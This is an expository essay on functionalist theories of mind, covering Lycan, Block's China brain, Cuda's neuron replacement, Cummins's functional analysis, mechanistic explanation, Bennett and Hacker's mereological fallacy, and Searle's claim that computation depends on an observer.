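We would naturally say that in state 2 the machine has already received a nickel. But the table doesn't specify what the states are made of, so anything that follows it counts as being in them. Lycan borrowed an example from the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss, a pail of water standing in the sun. We can call the water's condition at noon "state 1", its condition at one o'clock "state 2", and the sunlight that fell on it in between "a nickel". The pail has then gone from state 1 to state 2 on receiving a nickel and has given nothing out, as in the table. So many molecules are moving in the water that someone with enough patience could find a sequence of events to match a few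 moments of a human mind.

Block's account of machine tables already excludes the labels we made up. A system follows a table only if it would have obeyed the other entries had the input or the state been different, and nothing about the pail determines what it would have done with a dime. But his account doesn't exclude a natural system that, by an enormous fluke, would respond correctly to every input. Lycan's requirement does exclude it, because the currents in a pail of water have no purpose.

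A drawback is that whether something has a mind now depends partly on its history. Block points out that a newly created, cell-for-cell duplicate of you couldn't *remember* your bar mitzvah, because it never had one. Most people can accept that. But if natural selection is the only source of functions, the duplicate's parts have none, so Lycan's theory seems to imply that it isn't in pain when it burns its hand, even though it is physically just like you. A defender could loosen the requirement by allowing other sources of purpose, or by counting what a part now contributes to keeping the creature alive, but this would make it harder to exclude things that have the right organization only by accident.

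### A nation that runs a mind

Block's best-known example directly challenges machine functionalism. It describes a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head full of little men. Lights show which signals are arriving from the sense organs, buttons control the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man handles one entry in a machine table that describes you. One man, for example, waits until the card reads G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M. The Coke machine would need four men, and Block guesses that you might need a billion.

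Block then replaces the little men with China's population, about a billion people at the time. Each person gets a two-way radio, satellites display the state card, and for an hour they control the artificial body together. The system would probably be very slow, but Block sees no reason why a mind must work at our speed. If machine functionalism is true, the system has every mental state that you would have in its place. Block thinks we should doubt this, above all for *qualia*, the felt qualities of experiences, such as how a burn hurts. If the system has no qualia, it can be in the machine state that is supposed to be pain without feeling pain, so pain is not that state.

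Like Block, Lycan rejected machine functionalism. His reply to examples of this kind is that matching a machine table isn't enough, because the parts must also have the right functions. The citizens of China don't exist to serve as entries in a machine table. On Lycan's account the nation also has the wrong structure, because nothing between the whole system and its billion members corresponds to an analyser or a librarian.

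Neither difference fully answers Block's example. Officials gave every citizen a job on purpose, whereas nobody assigned jobs to the contents of the pail of water. If a designer's purposes can give parts functions, the citizens have functions. Otherwise, a robot that engineers built level by level to work just as we do would have no mind either. Block could also reorganise the country into departments, one for every subsystem in your head. Lycan would then have to accept that the nation feels pain or find another reason to deny it.

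Hilary Putnam, who first proposed that pain is a functional state, had tried to exclude such cases by ruling that nothing that feels pain can be divided into parts that can feel pain themselves. Block answers with a story about tiny people who fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons. The ships imitate our kind of matter so well that you can eat and breathe them, and after a few years they make up most of your body. Your synapses work as before, and Block sees no reason to think that you would feel any less. So a system can have a mind even if its parts have minds of their own. He says that what matters is how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole.

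Functionalists have complained that Block assumes what he needs to prove. David Cole, in a 1994 passage quoted in *Function and Phenomenology*, says that a critic who simply supposes a system with the right functional organisation and no experience has supposed that functionalism is false. That objection is fair against anyone who treats the supposition as a proof, but Block claims less. He admits that intuitions are unreliable, and that a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely to have feelings than a crowd of little men. But we know from our own case that brains can have feelings, and we don't know this about crowds. We also can't argue that pain is the best explanation of the system's screams, since somebody designed it to scream when we would.

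### Replacing Fred's neurons

A system that copied every one of your neurons would copy you much more closely than Block's nation does. John Searle held that even this wouldn't be enough to give it a mind, because a device that reproduces only the pattern of neuron firings leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states. Tom Cuda replied in *Against Neural Chauvinism* (1985) with the story of Fred, whose neurons are replaced in stages by homunculi that do the same work. At each stage we can ask whether this is still Fred and whether he is still conscious. The argument is aimed at people who, like Searle, think that consciousness is physical. A dualist could say that Fred's soul departs at some point, but a physicalist who thinks Fred loses consciousness has to find a physical change that explains the loss.

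Suppose Fred is fully conscious at the start and not conscious at all at the end. If his experience stops suddenly, then one neuron out of billions made the difference between a normal inner life and none. If it fades, then halfway through, Fred looks at a bright red tomato, has only a faint experience of it, and sincerely reports that it looks as vivid as ever. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, David Chalmers (1995) developed this second possibility and found it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience.

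Fred's reports can't settle the matter, because the homunculi guarantee that he will say the same things whether or not his experience has faded. Pointing out that no single replacement seems to matter doesn't help either, since a heap of sand disappears if we keep removing grains, even though no single grain makes the difference. The argument depends on the claim that people can't be so wrong about what they experience. That is plausible for ordinary people, but someone who thinks that neurons matter can answer that Fred is no longer an ordinary person.

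If the argument works, it helps Lycan against Searle but causes trouble for his requirement about purpose. Natural selection didn't produce the homunculi in Fred's head. Lycan could say that they inherit their functions from the neurons they replace, just as an artificial heart valve inherits the function of controlling blood flow. But suppose someone assembled an exact copy of the final Fred from scratch. The copy's homunculi would have replaced nothing, so on a strict reading they would have no functions to inherit. Lycan would have to say that Fred is conscious and his copy is not, even though the two are physically identical.

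### What the levels leave out

In a review of Lycan's later work, Thomas Polger and Owen Flanagan wrote that the homuncular part of his theory had become too widely accepted to distinguish it from other kinds of functionalism. Lycan seems to have felt the same about the teleological part. *Teleofunctionalism Uber Alles?* reports that he answered "I seem to have won" when someone asked him about rivals to his 1987 account.

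Experience remained difficult to explain. We could trace the damage-registering subsystem down to its chemistry and still not see why its activity hurts. Philosophers call this the explanatory gap. Cuda's argument wouldn't close it even if everyone accepted it. Chalmers accepts that any system with our detailed organisation has experiences like ours, but he thinks a law of nature links the two and that experience is something more than organisation. Lycan holds that they are the same thing, and a story about replacing neurons doesn't settle which of them is right.

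Lycan didn't deny that there is a gap. In a 2004 passage quoted in Closer To Truth's *Lycan's Homuncular Functionalism*, he says that it "is not confined to consciousness" or even to the mind. Many facts depend on a point of view, he argues, and nobody can explain those either without first granting that two things are identical. You can't tell from a complete map of a town where on it you are, for example, yet nobody concludes that your location is something over and above the streets. This is a good reason not to infer from the gap that experience is non-physical. But only someone who already has a point of view can wonder where they are on the map, and we wanted to know why the damage-registering subsystem's activity gives anyone a point of view at all.

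## Cummins: explaining a capacity by analysing it into other capacities

Lycan wanted every part of a mind to have a purpose, and his hierarchy is real only if the brain contains a physical part for each job. Robert Cummins had already described a way to explain a system's capacities without requiring either, in *Functional Analysis* (1975). He wrote about science in general, and his examples include hearts, kidneys, circuits and factories as well as minds.

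Cummins began by rejecting the common assumption that a thing's function explains why it is there. When a biologist says that the function of the heart is to circulate blood, she seems to be explaining why animals have hearts. The philosophers Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel tried to reconstruct this explanation as a deduction from the fact that blood circulates to the conclusion that there is a heart. Cummins objected that the conclusion doesn't follow, because an artificial pump can circulate blood too. Even a valid deduction wouldn't explain why the heart is there. We can deduce the height of a building from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the building is that tall. Cummins concluded that the heart's pumping instead explains how the circulatory system carries blood around the body.

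### Rising in water and working on a line

Cummins treats capacities as dispositions, as Ryle did, but he also wants to explain them. Most things don't dissolve in water as sugar does, so some special fact about sugar must account for the difference. He describes two strategies for explaining dispositions, subsumption and analysis.

*Subsumption* means showing that the disposition is an instance of a general law. Cummins's example is the tendency of some objects to rise in water, which the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy called "elevancy". Suppose you hold a one-litre, 0.6-kilogram block of wood under water. By Archimedes' principle, the water pushes up with a force equal to the weight of the water the block displaces. A litre of water weighs about 9.8 newtons and the block weighs about 5.9, so when you let go, a net force of about 3.9 newtons pushes the block up to the surface. The same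 laws apply to a stone that sinks, and the only special fact about the block is that it is less dense than water.

*Analysis* means breaking the disposition into several others, so that exercising those in an organised way amounts to exercising the original one. Cummins's clearest example is an assembly line. On a line that makes chairs, workers at successive points might cut the wood, drill it, glue the joints and varnish the result. We explain how the line can make chairs by listing what each worker can do and the order in which they do it, not by citing a law of nature specific to chair-making lines. The order matters because glue holds badly on varnished wood. Cummins says that the subcapacities must have a "program", meaning only that we could draw their organisation as a flow chart.

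The strategies fit together, because we can keep analysing until we reach subcapacities simple enough for general laws to cover. In biology, Cummins says, this happens when "pure physiology takes over". Like Dennett, he therefore expects an analysis to end in things that physics and chemistry can explain, but unlike Dennett, he doesn't describe any part as an agent.

Psychologists used analysis before they had computer programs to inspire them. The behaviourist John Watson explained how a rat runs a maze by breaking the run into a chain of conditioned responses, in which each response, or something the rat meets as a result of it, triggers the next. Cummins thought that Watson's theory had limited value but that his strategy was right. Subsumption suits changes of state, such as the block's starting to move, whereas psychologists mostly want to explain capacities. Cummins (1983) later argued,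 in *Analysis and Subsumption in the Behaviorism of Hull*, that even the work of Clark Hull, a behaviourist who believed he was looking for laws, makes better sense as an analysis of capacities.

### What it is to function as a pump

Cummins used the idea of analysis to define a function. Let s be a system that can do something, ψ. Let x be a part of s, let φ be something that x can do, and let A be an analysis of how s is able to ψ. Then x functions as a φ in s, relative to A, just in case

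1. x is capable of φ-ing in s; and
2. A accounts appropriately and adequately for s's capacity to ψ, in part by citing x's capacity to φ in s.

For example, s might be the circulatory system, and ψ might be carrying food, oxygen and waste around the body. The heart, x, functions as a pump because it can pump and because its pumping is part of a good explanation of how the system carries these things.

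Under the first condition, a thing can only have a function it is able to perform. This isn't enough on its own, since a brick can hold a door open but doesn't function as a doorstop while it is part of a wall. The second condition connects the function to a larger system.

The phrase "relative to A" allows one thing to have different functions in different explanations. If the assembly line also makes picture frames, which need no holes, drilling is a worker's function in making chairs but not in making frames. We normally don't mention the analysis when we call the heart a pump, because everyone has circulation in mind. Cummins thought that "The heart functions as a noise-maker" would sound natural if a psychologist were explaining some effect of hearing a regular thump.

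The definition also avoids a regress that Cummins found in earlier accounts. If a part's function is whatever it contributes to the function of the system containing it, we need to know that system's function, which depends on the function of whatever contains that system. Eventually we reach something that isn't part of a larger system with a function, such as a single-celled organism in a pond. On Cummins's definition, the containing system needs only a capacity, not a function of its own.

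### How much an analysis explains

An analysis can be true and still be pointless. Cummins made one up in which every part of the circulatory system constantly makes its own sound, and the sounds combine into a "circulatory noise". The heart gives the noise its throb, and the noise can speed up and slow down because the heart can. This is all presumably true, but it is a poor reason to say that the function of the heart is to throb. Cummins's explanation is that analysis is worth more

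1. the less sophisticated the subcapacities are than the capacity we are explaining;
2. the more they differ from it in type; and
3. the more complex their organisation is.

The circuit that picks the larger of 6 and 5 scores much better on these measures than the circulatory noise.

| Measure | Circulatory noise | Picking the larger number |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler subcapacities | Hardly: making one sound is much like making the combined sound | Yes: a switch only opens and closes |
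| Different in type | No: every part makes a sound, and so does the whole | Yes: opening and closing isn't comparing numbers |
| Complex organisation | No: the sounds simply add together | Yes: the wiring gives the left-hand columns priority |

The measures tend to rise and fall together. If the subcapacities are very simple and quite unlike the capacity being explained, only a sophisticated organisation of them can produce it. Cummins thought this was why the theory of automata, or idealised computing machines, was so promising for psychology. It shows how a system that can do little more than store ones and zeros could solve logic problems. The emphasis on organisation also supports the functionalist claim that very different things can have the same mental capacity. When organisation explains nearly everything, a person and a machine may solve a problem in substantially the same way. A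 bell and a synthesiser may make similar sounds, but we would not expect similar explanations, because organisation explains so little about the bell.

Valéry's division of the inventor does badly on all three measures. Choosing well is nearly as sophisticated as inventing and is the same type of achievement, and a two-step program is not very complex.

Cummins offers no units for sophistication or complexity, and no threshold below which an analysis stops being appropriate. He admits that the difference is one of degree and that this "may be philosophically disappointing". Vague measures are still useful for comparing analyses of the same capacity. They are less useful as a strict test that excludes every bad analysis. Figdor's requirements that the parts' capacities be distinct and simpler are meant to provide such a test.

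### Baking a cake without inner cooks

Cummins uses the example of baking a cake to show that subcapacities need not belong to parts. A person who knows nothing about cookery can bake a cake by following a recipe, if each instruction is easy enough. The same person measures, stirs and puts the mixture in the oven, so we can explain their capacity to bake by citing other capacities of the whole person. For such cases, Cummins adjusts his definition so that the activity has the function. The function of stirring, for example, might be to keep the mixture from sticking to the bottom of the pot.

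Cummins gave an example from mental arithmetic in his 1983 book *The Nature of Psychological Explanation*. In a passage quoted by Atkinson (1998), in *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, he analyses his capacity to multiply 27 by 32 into capacities such as multiplying 2 by 7 and adding 5 and 1. These are steps in the method that children learn at school:

- 27 × 2: 2 × 7 is 14, so write 4 and carry 1; 2 × 2 is 4, and the carried 1 makes 5. The result is 54.
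- 27 × 30: 3 × 7 is 21, so write 1 and carry 2; 3 × 2 is 6, and the carried 2 makes 8. With a zero on the end, the result is 810.
- 54 + 810: 4 and 0 make 4, 5 and 1 make 6, and the 8 stays as it is. The answer is 864.

Cummins himself does the multiplying and adding. He says that, as far as anyone knows, his components do not have these capacities, and that we seem to learn nothing from the analysis about what those components are.

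Such an analysis can also explain why the afterimage you see on a wall after staring at a bright light seems to shrink as you walk towards it. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, describes how Cummins analysed this into the capacities to tell whether an object is present, to determine its distance and the size of its image on the retina, and to work out its apparent size from both. An ordinary object casts a larger image on the retina as you approach, which makes up for the shorter distance, so it seems to stay the same size. The afterimage covers the same patch of retina wherever you stand, so halving the distance halves the computed size.

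The cake example shows that we can analyse a capacity without positing inner agents, and that one part can serve several subcapacities, since the cook uses the same hands for measuring and stirring. Cummins has the whole person read the recipe, so he doesn't need the little man who reads the manual on tying shoes in Fodor's account. But the recipe doesn't explain how the cook understands the instructions, and Ryle's regress arose from just that kind of question.

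We could analyse reading in turn into recognising letters, recognising words and grasping how the words fit together. Further analysis would soon reach steps that nobody would describe as things the person does, such as picking out the edges of a letter. Cummins says that in explaining a capacity, analysis "is only the first step; instantiation is the second", in a passage from his 1983 book quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*. Instantiation here means how a physical system actually has the capacities on the list. So Cummins requires something physical that has all the subcapacities, but not a separate physical part for each one.

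### History or present role

Cummins defines a part's function only by what the part can do now and what that contributes to the larger system's capacities. Larry Wright had argued in 1973 that a function also has to explain why the part is there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, like Lycan, looked to natural selection for that explanation. Roughly, they held that a part's function is what earlier parts of the same kind did that led selection to favour them.

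Anyone who defines functions by history can say, as Lycan did, that a damaged part is failing at its job. But under Cummins's first condition, a heart that can no longer pump has lost the function of pumping. His supporters can reply that a capacity depends on conditions. Many failing hearts can pump well enough with medication, so they still have the capacity, and we can explain the patient's trouble by saying that the whole circulation now depends on the medication too. This reply works for many patients, but not for a heart that no treatment could restart.

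Critics also complain that Cummins attributes functions too freely. If a bit of dirt gets stuck in a pipe and happens to let water through in only one direction, the pipe gains a capacity that the dirt helps to explain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cummins replies that this analysis is uninteresting because the dirt's capacity to obstruct the flow is neither simpler than the pipe's capacity nor really different in kind. This reply works for one piece of dirt, but it would not work if a lot of dirt, by an enormous fluke, settled into a complicated arrangement that could add numbers. Cummins would then have to say that each piece had a function, while someone who thinks that functions need a history would say that none did.

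Cummins had his own argument against explaining a part's presence by its function. Many single-celled organisms that live in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that expels the water that keeps seeping in. Some marine species have one too, although they are in danger of losing water instead. The vacuole is almost certainly present for the same reason in both, so Cummins inferred that what it does can't explain why it is there. Mutations alter an organism's genetic plan whether or not the result is useful, and natural selection can remove bad plans but cannot rewrite them.

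McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, replied that removing bad plans is enough. What a structure does doesn't affect which mutations occur, but it does affect which of them survive to later generations. You have a heart partly because your ancestors' hearts pumped, even though your own heart's pumping didn't cause you to have one. McClamrock is right, and the marine vacuoles don't show otherwise, since a structure can persist after the use that once favoured it has gone.

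McClamrock deals with Cummins's other examples in a similar way. Cummins said that if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, we would still say that their wings were for flying. This counts against defining functions by present usefulness, but not by past usefulness, because flying did help the pigeons' ancestors. Cummins also imagined a hollow that a glacier left in a stone and that people now use for holy water. The glacier explains why the hollow exists, but McClamrock points out that the stone has its place in the ritual because the hollow holds water.

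McClamrock agrees with Cummins, however, that the main aim of functional analysis is to explain what a system can do now, which doesn't require knowing its history. William Harvey worked out in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. A newly created, cell-for-cell duplicate of a person caused trouble for Lycan, but in Cummins's sense its heart functions as a pump as soon as it starts moving blood. History matters when we want to say that a part is failing at its job, or when a theory like Lycan's makes having a mind depend on what the parts are for.

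### A finished explanation or a sketch of a mechanism

A psychologist who follows Cummins can analyse a capacity before anyone knows which parts of the brain are involved. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that such an analysis is an unfinished *mechanistic explanation*, which explains what a system does by its physical parts, their activities and their arrangement. Piccinini's announcement of the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, describes the analysis as a "sketch" that leaves out some structural aspects of the mechanism and becomes a full mechanistic explanation when someone fills them in. On this view, psychologists and neuroscientists describe the same mechanisms in different amounts of detail.

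Piccinini and Craver want to distinguish real subcapacities from arbitrary divisions of a performance. In a passage quoted in *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*, they say that a genuine subcapacity "must be exhibited by specific components or specific configurations of components". Otherwise, a flow chart may show only how a system *could* do something. You can also multiply 27 by 32 by writing down 27 thirty-two times and adding up the column. A chart of either method would predict the right answer, but a person who uses one on a given occasion isn't using the other.

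Weiskopf answers that we can tell a possible analysis from the actual one by collecting evidence, and the evidence need not come from the brain. If we analyse a child's capacity to divide into copying numbers, multiplying and adding, we can test separately whether the child can do each. Mistakes and timing also help show which method someone is using. Someone who uses the school method but always forgets to carry will say that 27 × 32 is 654, and someone who adds up a column of 27s will take much longer over 27 × 32 than over 27 × 12.

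In *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, Rumana (2025) discusses a real experiment of this kind, which the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro had used against Piccinini and Craver. In 1969 the psychologist Saul Sternberg gave people a list of numbers to remember and then asked whether a test number had been on it. If they had gone through the list and stopped at a match, they would have answered faster when the number was there. With a list of six, they would have needed an average of 3.5 comparisons when the number was on the list and six when it wasn't. They took equally long either way, so Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list every time. This seems to explain completely why finding a match doesn't make people faster, although it mentions no part of the brain.

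Weiskopf makes a bolder claim about models that *do* have parts, which is that they can explain a capacity even if those parts don't match distinct parts of the brain. ALCOVE, a computer model of how people put things into categories, compares each new item with remembered examples and has "gates" that control how much attention each feature gets. The brain may have no attention gate in any one place, and its memories of examples may be spread over much of the cortex. Weiskopf thinks ALCOVE can still explain categorisation, because researchers can change its settings or damage it and learn how performance would change. Adding detail to the model would describe the same functions more precisely, but need not bring us any closer to a map of the brain.

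Another of his examples is less convincing. John Hummel and Irving Biederman's model of object recognition includes links that carry signals infinitely fast, so that distant cells can fire together. Hummel and Biederman knew that no such links exist. Their model may explain what firing together contributes to recognising an object, but it doesn't identify the mechanism needed to explain how real cells fire together.

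Mark Povich, who defends the mechanistic side, agrees with Weiskopf that an explanation should let us say what would happen if things were different and help us control the outcome, but they disagree about which models meet that standard. Povich also warns against tying explanation too closely to prediction, which is a fair caution about some of the evidence for functional analysis. For example, a reader who commented on Piccinini's announcement noted that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could predict, with about 90% accuracy, how people would tackle puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Such accuracy is good evidence that an analysis has the steps right, but it doesn't explain how people can carry them out.

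*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* is sympathetic to Piccinini and Craver but finds two faults in their case. First, they say how psychologists *ought* to support their theories, which doesn't show what those theories already are. To show that, they could examine whether psychologists have gradually replaced functional terms with the names of neural structures. Second, their claim that functional analyses are incomplete mechanistic explanations covers too much. An analysis like the cake recipe assigns subcapacities to the whole person, whereas a mechanistic explanation assigns them to parts, so the recipe can't be an incomplete version of the mechanism. The claim is more plausible for diagrams whose boxes are supposed to be components, as in Lycan's face recogniser and homuncular theories in general.

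Rumana thinks the dispute depends on what a task is. If a task is just whatever some mechanism does, functional analysis has no subject matter of its own. But 864 is the right answer to 27 × 32 whether a child, a calculator or nobody works it out. If tasks set such standards independently of the mechanisms that perform them, an analysis that relates people's behaviour to a task includes something that a description of their brains leaves out.

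Even so, a homuncular functionalist can't stop at the functional analysis. Sternberg's result shows that people check the whole list, but not whether the checking takes any intelligence. To discharge the checker, someone has to show how a physical system could compare the numbers without understanding them, as the relays did for 6 and 5. Cummins requires the same thing in his second step, instantiation. The brain doesn't need a separate part for each comparison, since one circuit could make them all in turn, or many scattered cells could make them together.

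## Hacker and Searle: why simpler parts may not remove the interpreter

The relays that pick the larger of 6 and 5 contain nothing that understands numbers, and a homuncular functionalist hopes to break every mental capacity down into parts that likewise understand nothing. Peter Hacker and John Searle object on grounds that don't depend on how simple the parts are. Hacker thinks it makes no sense to say that part of a brain compares or decides anything, however small the decision. Searle thinks that even the simplest switches handle ones and zeros only because somebody outside the system interprets their states that way.

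### Words for whole animals

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), Hacker and the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett use the name "mereological fallacy" for saying of a part what can sensibly be said only of the whole. (Mereology is the study of parts and wholes.) They take the idea from Aristotle, who said that calling the soul angry is like saying that it weaves or builds, when it is the person who does these things. Bennett and Hacker apply the same reasoning to the brain.

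Bennett and Hacker think "sees" and "decides" apply only to whole animals because of how we use behaviour to apply these words. They need this reason because some other psychological words do apply to parts, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. Their view doesn't imply that whole animals contain something that no mechanism could have. A clock's timekeeping is entirely mechanical, even though its gears don't keep time individually.

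We learn what "pain" means partly by learning that people who shriek and clutch a burnt hand are in pain. Nobody discovered this by correlating shrieks with pain, because you can't look for a correlation until you can tell when someone is in pain. Bennett and Hacker, following Wittgenstein, call such behaviour a *criterion*, meaning that its connection with pain is part of what the word means. They aren't behaviourists, since they accept that someone can hide their pain. But they claim that a psychological word makes sense only when applied to something that could intelligibly behave in the matching way. We can't say what it would be for an oyster to behave thoughtfully, so it makes no sense to say that an oyster thinks. An animal that sees can peer under a hedge or leap away from a predator, but its visual cortex can't. "The visual cortex sees the tree" is therefore meaningless rather than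 false, and no experiment could show that it is true.

If Bennett and Hacker are right, Dennett's solution to Hume's problem fails at the start. Dennett wanted simple users for the brain's maps and messages, but they deny that the brain contains any maps. Patterns of firing in the visual cortex correspond to points in the visual field, but to discover a mapping "is not to discover a map". On their view, a map needs somebody who can read it, knows its conventions and can find their way with it. They also deny that computers calculate, any more than slide rules do. So they would deny that the relays interpret anything, even in a simple way.

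But the clock example also helps the functionalist. We can explain how a clock keeps time by describing a spring that pulls, a catch that releases one tooth of a wheel at a time, and gears that turn the hands. None of these parts keeps time. So even if only a whole animal can see, we may still explain its seeing by what its parts do, as long as we describe the parts without words like "see". Cummins can accept this restriction, because his method doesn't require him to call any part an agent. Dennett would find it harder to accept, because his intermediate homunculi recognise questions and ignore irrelevant ways to parse a sentence.

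### Sort of believing

Dennett agreed with more of this than his critics expected. According to Lim's (2009) review of *Neuroscience and Philosophy*, the book that collects the debate, he had already written "I understand English, my brain doesn't". He reserves full belief for people, but he thinks some brain processes are enough like guessing and deciding to justify extending those words to them. A small child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor without quite knowing what a doctor is, and in the same way part of a brain can sort of believe there is an open door ahead. Lim reports that Dennett calls this the "enabling move" that lets neuroscientists analyse a person's powers at all.

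Bennett and Hacker reply that the child's behaviour justifies saying she "sort of believes" that her father is a doctor. She says that Daddy is a doctor and points to his office when someone asks where the doctor is. No part of her brain can say or point to anything. If resemblance were enough, they add, the brain would be "sort of" an ocean, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them. They also ask whether a part of the brain that sort of believes something has a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

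Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, presents Dennett's difficulty as a dilemma. If he applies psychological words to parts of the brain, he commits the mereological fallacy, and if he doesn't, he can't use his method. But she notes that Bennett and Hacker allow exceptions for derivative, analogous and metaphorical uses, and for words that merely sound the same. They give an example of a successful analogy, the comparison with flowing water that led to a theory of electricity. Physicists could measure electric current and write equations for it without taking the comparison literally. Dennett therefore needs a diluted sense of "believes" that we can check without already accepting homuncular functionalism.

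Dennett's own account of belief offers a test. He calls something an intentional system if we can usefully predict what it will do by assuming that it behaves rationally, and *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) applies this test to any object. We can run it on a part of the brain without holding any view about homunculi. But thermostats pass it too, and Bennett and Hacker object that saying a thermostat sort of believes the room is too hot adds nothing to engineering. Dennett's example of the mathematicians raises another difficulty. We can predict that they will say thirty-five whatever is going on inside them, so a successful prediction like this can't show that we have found a simpler interpreter.

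A better way to dilute a word such as "believes" is to list what the part does that a full believer also does. Bennett and Hacker challenge Dennett to describe an experiment that would show that a girl's prefrontal cortex sort of believes the cat is under the sofa. Suppose researchers found a group of cells there that start firing when she sees the cat run under the sofa, keep firing while it is out of sight, and stop when it comes out. Suppose also that silencing these cells makes her look elsewhere, and stimulating them in an empty room makes her go to the sofa. We could then say that the cells sort of believe the cat is under the sofa, and mean only that they do these things. The claim could turn out to be false, and checking it doesn't require any theory of homunculi. We can use it to predict where the girl will look, but not to conclude that the cells have reasons or know what a cat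 is.

Bennett and Hacker could answer that this experiment shows only that the cells help the *girl* to believe something, and that "sort of believes" is now just another name for the list. That is true, but Dennett can accept it, because replacing the term with the list is part of discharging a homunculus. He still has to explain how the cells do the things on the list.

Bennett and Hacker's complaint is much stronger when nobody has a list. Saying that the hippocampus "sort of remembers for a short while" explains nothing, they argue. They make a similar objection to Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga's account of patients whose cerebral hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Sperry and Gazzaniga explained the patients' odd behaviour by saying that one hemisphere doesn't know what the other has seen. Bennett and Hacker reply that the cut connection and the different functions of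 the two hemispheres explain part of the behaviour, and that talk of ignorant hemispheres adds nothing. Figdor has a separate reply to them that doesn't rely on weakening the words' meanings.

Searle disagreed with Hacker in the same debate. He grants that it is odd to say the brain thinks, but holds that thinking happens *in* the brain, just as digestion happens in the stomach. His objection to homunculi therefore can't rest on the claim that mental events don't happen in the brain. Bennett and Hacker reply that "in the prefrontal lobes" is never the right answer to the question of where someone decided to get married.

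### Who reads the zeros and ones?

In his Chinese Room argument of 1980, Searle argued that a person could run a program for understanding Chinese without understanding any Chinese. He concluded that syntax, meaning the rules for handling symbols by their form, isn't enough for semantics, meaning what the symbols are about. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) decided that he had conceded too much by assuming that a computer at least has syntax as a matter of physical fact.

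Searle illustrates how he sees Dennett's method with a machine that multiplies six by eight. The homunculus at the top says he can do this. Below him, a stupider one says he can't multiply but can add, and he adds six to itself seven times. Further down are homunculi who can't add but can convert decimal numbers to binary, and below them are others who can only operate on binary symbols. At the bottom, a crowd of them just say "Zero one, zero one". Dennett thinks the homunculi are gone at this point, but Searle asks what makes anything at the bottom a zero or a one.

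His argument runs as follows.

1. Computing is manipulating symbols, such as zeros and ones, according to rules.
2. No physical property makes something a symbol. An engineer can use 4 volts for one digit and 7 volts for the other, or use water in pipes instead.
3. So a physical state is a zero or a one only relative to someone who uses or interprets it that way.
4. A computer from a shop has users outside it, but the brain does not.
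5. So the brain doesn't compute anything in itself, and a theorist who says that it does has assumed a user inside it.

Making the parts simpler doesn't remove the interpreter, because the third step applies as much to one switch as to a whole program. Searle notes that his opponents readily admit the circuit "does not really multiply" and that multiplication is our description of it. He thinks they should say the same about the zeros and ones.

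The comparing circuit gives some support to the third step. We read a wire as 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, but we could just as well do the reverse for both the inputs and the output. On-on-off would then stand for 001, or 1, instead of 110, or 6.

| First number | Second number | Output | If on means 1 | If on means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on-on-off | on-off-on | on | 6 and 5, answer 1 | 1 and 2, answer 0 |
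| on-off-on | on-on-off | off | 5 and 6, answer 0 | 2 and 1, answer 1 |
| on-on-off | on-on-off | off | 6 and 6, answer 0 | 1 and 1, answer 1 |

On the usual reading, the circuit's output indicates whether the first number is larger than the second, and on the reverse reading, whether it is at least as large. The last row shows that these are different questions. Every answer in both columns is correct, and nothing in the wiring makes one reading the right one.

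### What the wiring settles

Searle also said that, on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program. By the same reasoning, he said, a big enough wall would be running every program.

The usual reply is that a system computes something only if its physical states cause one another in the right way, so a match of this kind isn't enough. In David Chalmers's detailed version of this reply, the separate parts of a computation's state must correspond to separate parts of the system, and these must affect one another as the computation requires, for every input and state it could have had. The wall fails this test, as Lycan's pail of water did, because no part of it would have responded correctly if someone had pressed a different key.

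Searle expected this reply. He mentions unpublished work by Brian Smith, Vinod Goel and John Batali that makes causal relations between states part of the definition of computation, and he accepts that this probably stops a wall from counting as running a program. But he says it doesn't solve the main problem, because a state still counts as computational only when someone gives it a computational role.

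Each side is partly right, because the wiring rules out nearly every description someone might invent, including WordStar, but fits both columns of the table. Whether that matters depends on what we want to explain. An animal could have this circuit in its head, with its eyes setting the first three wires by how much food is on the left and the other three by how much is on the right. If the animal turned left when the output was on and right when it was off, it would go left exactly when there was more food on the left, whether we called "on" 1, 0 or nothing at all. We could then explain its choice by the wiring and its connections to the eyes and legs, without an interpreter.

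This is enough to discharge the homunculus who compares the piles, but we would need a theory of representation to show that the wires *represent* amounts of food. Someone who agrees with Lycan might say that the wires represent food because natural selection shaped them to track it. Searle could accept the whole explanation of the animal's choice but say that it describes a physical mechanism with no computation in it.

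Searle also claims that zeros and ones "have no causal powers at all", so a program can't explain what a brain does. This would count against Cummins as well as Dennett. A word processor simulates a typewriter, but nobody concludes that typewriters work by running word-processing programs. Searle makes an exception for people who consciously follow rules, so he could accept Cummins's analysis of multiplying 27 by 32 in your head. But he rejects the question of how the visual system uses the size of an object's retinal image to compute the object's distance. He compares it to asking how a nail computes the distance it should travel into the board.

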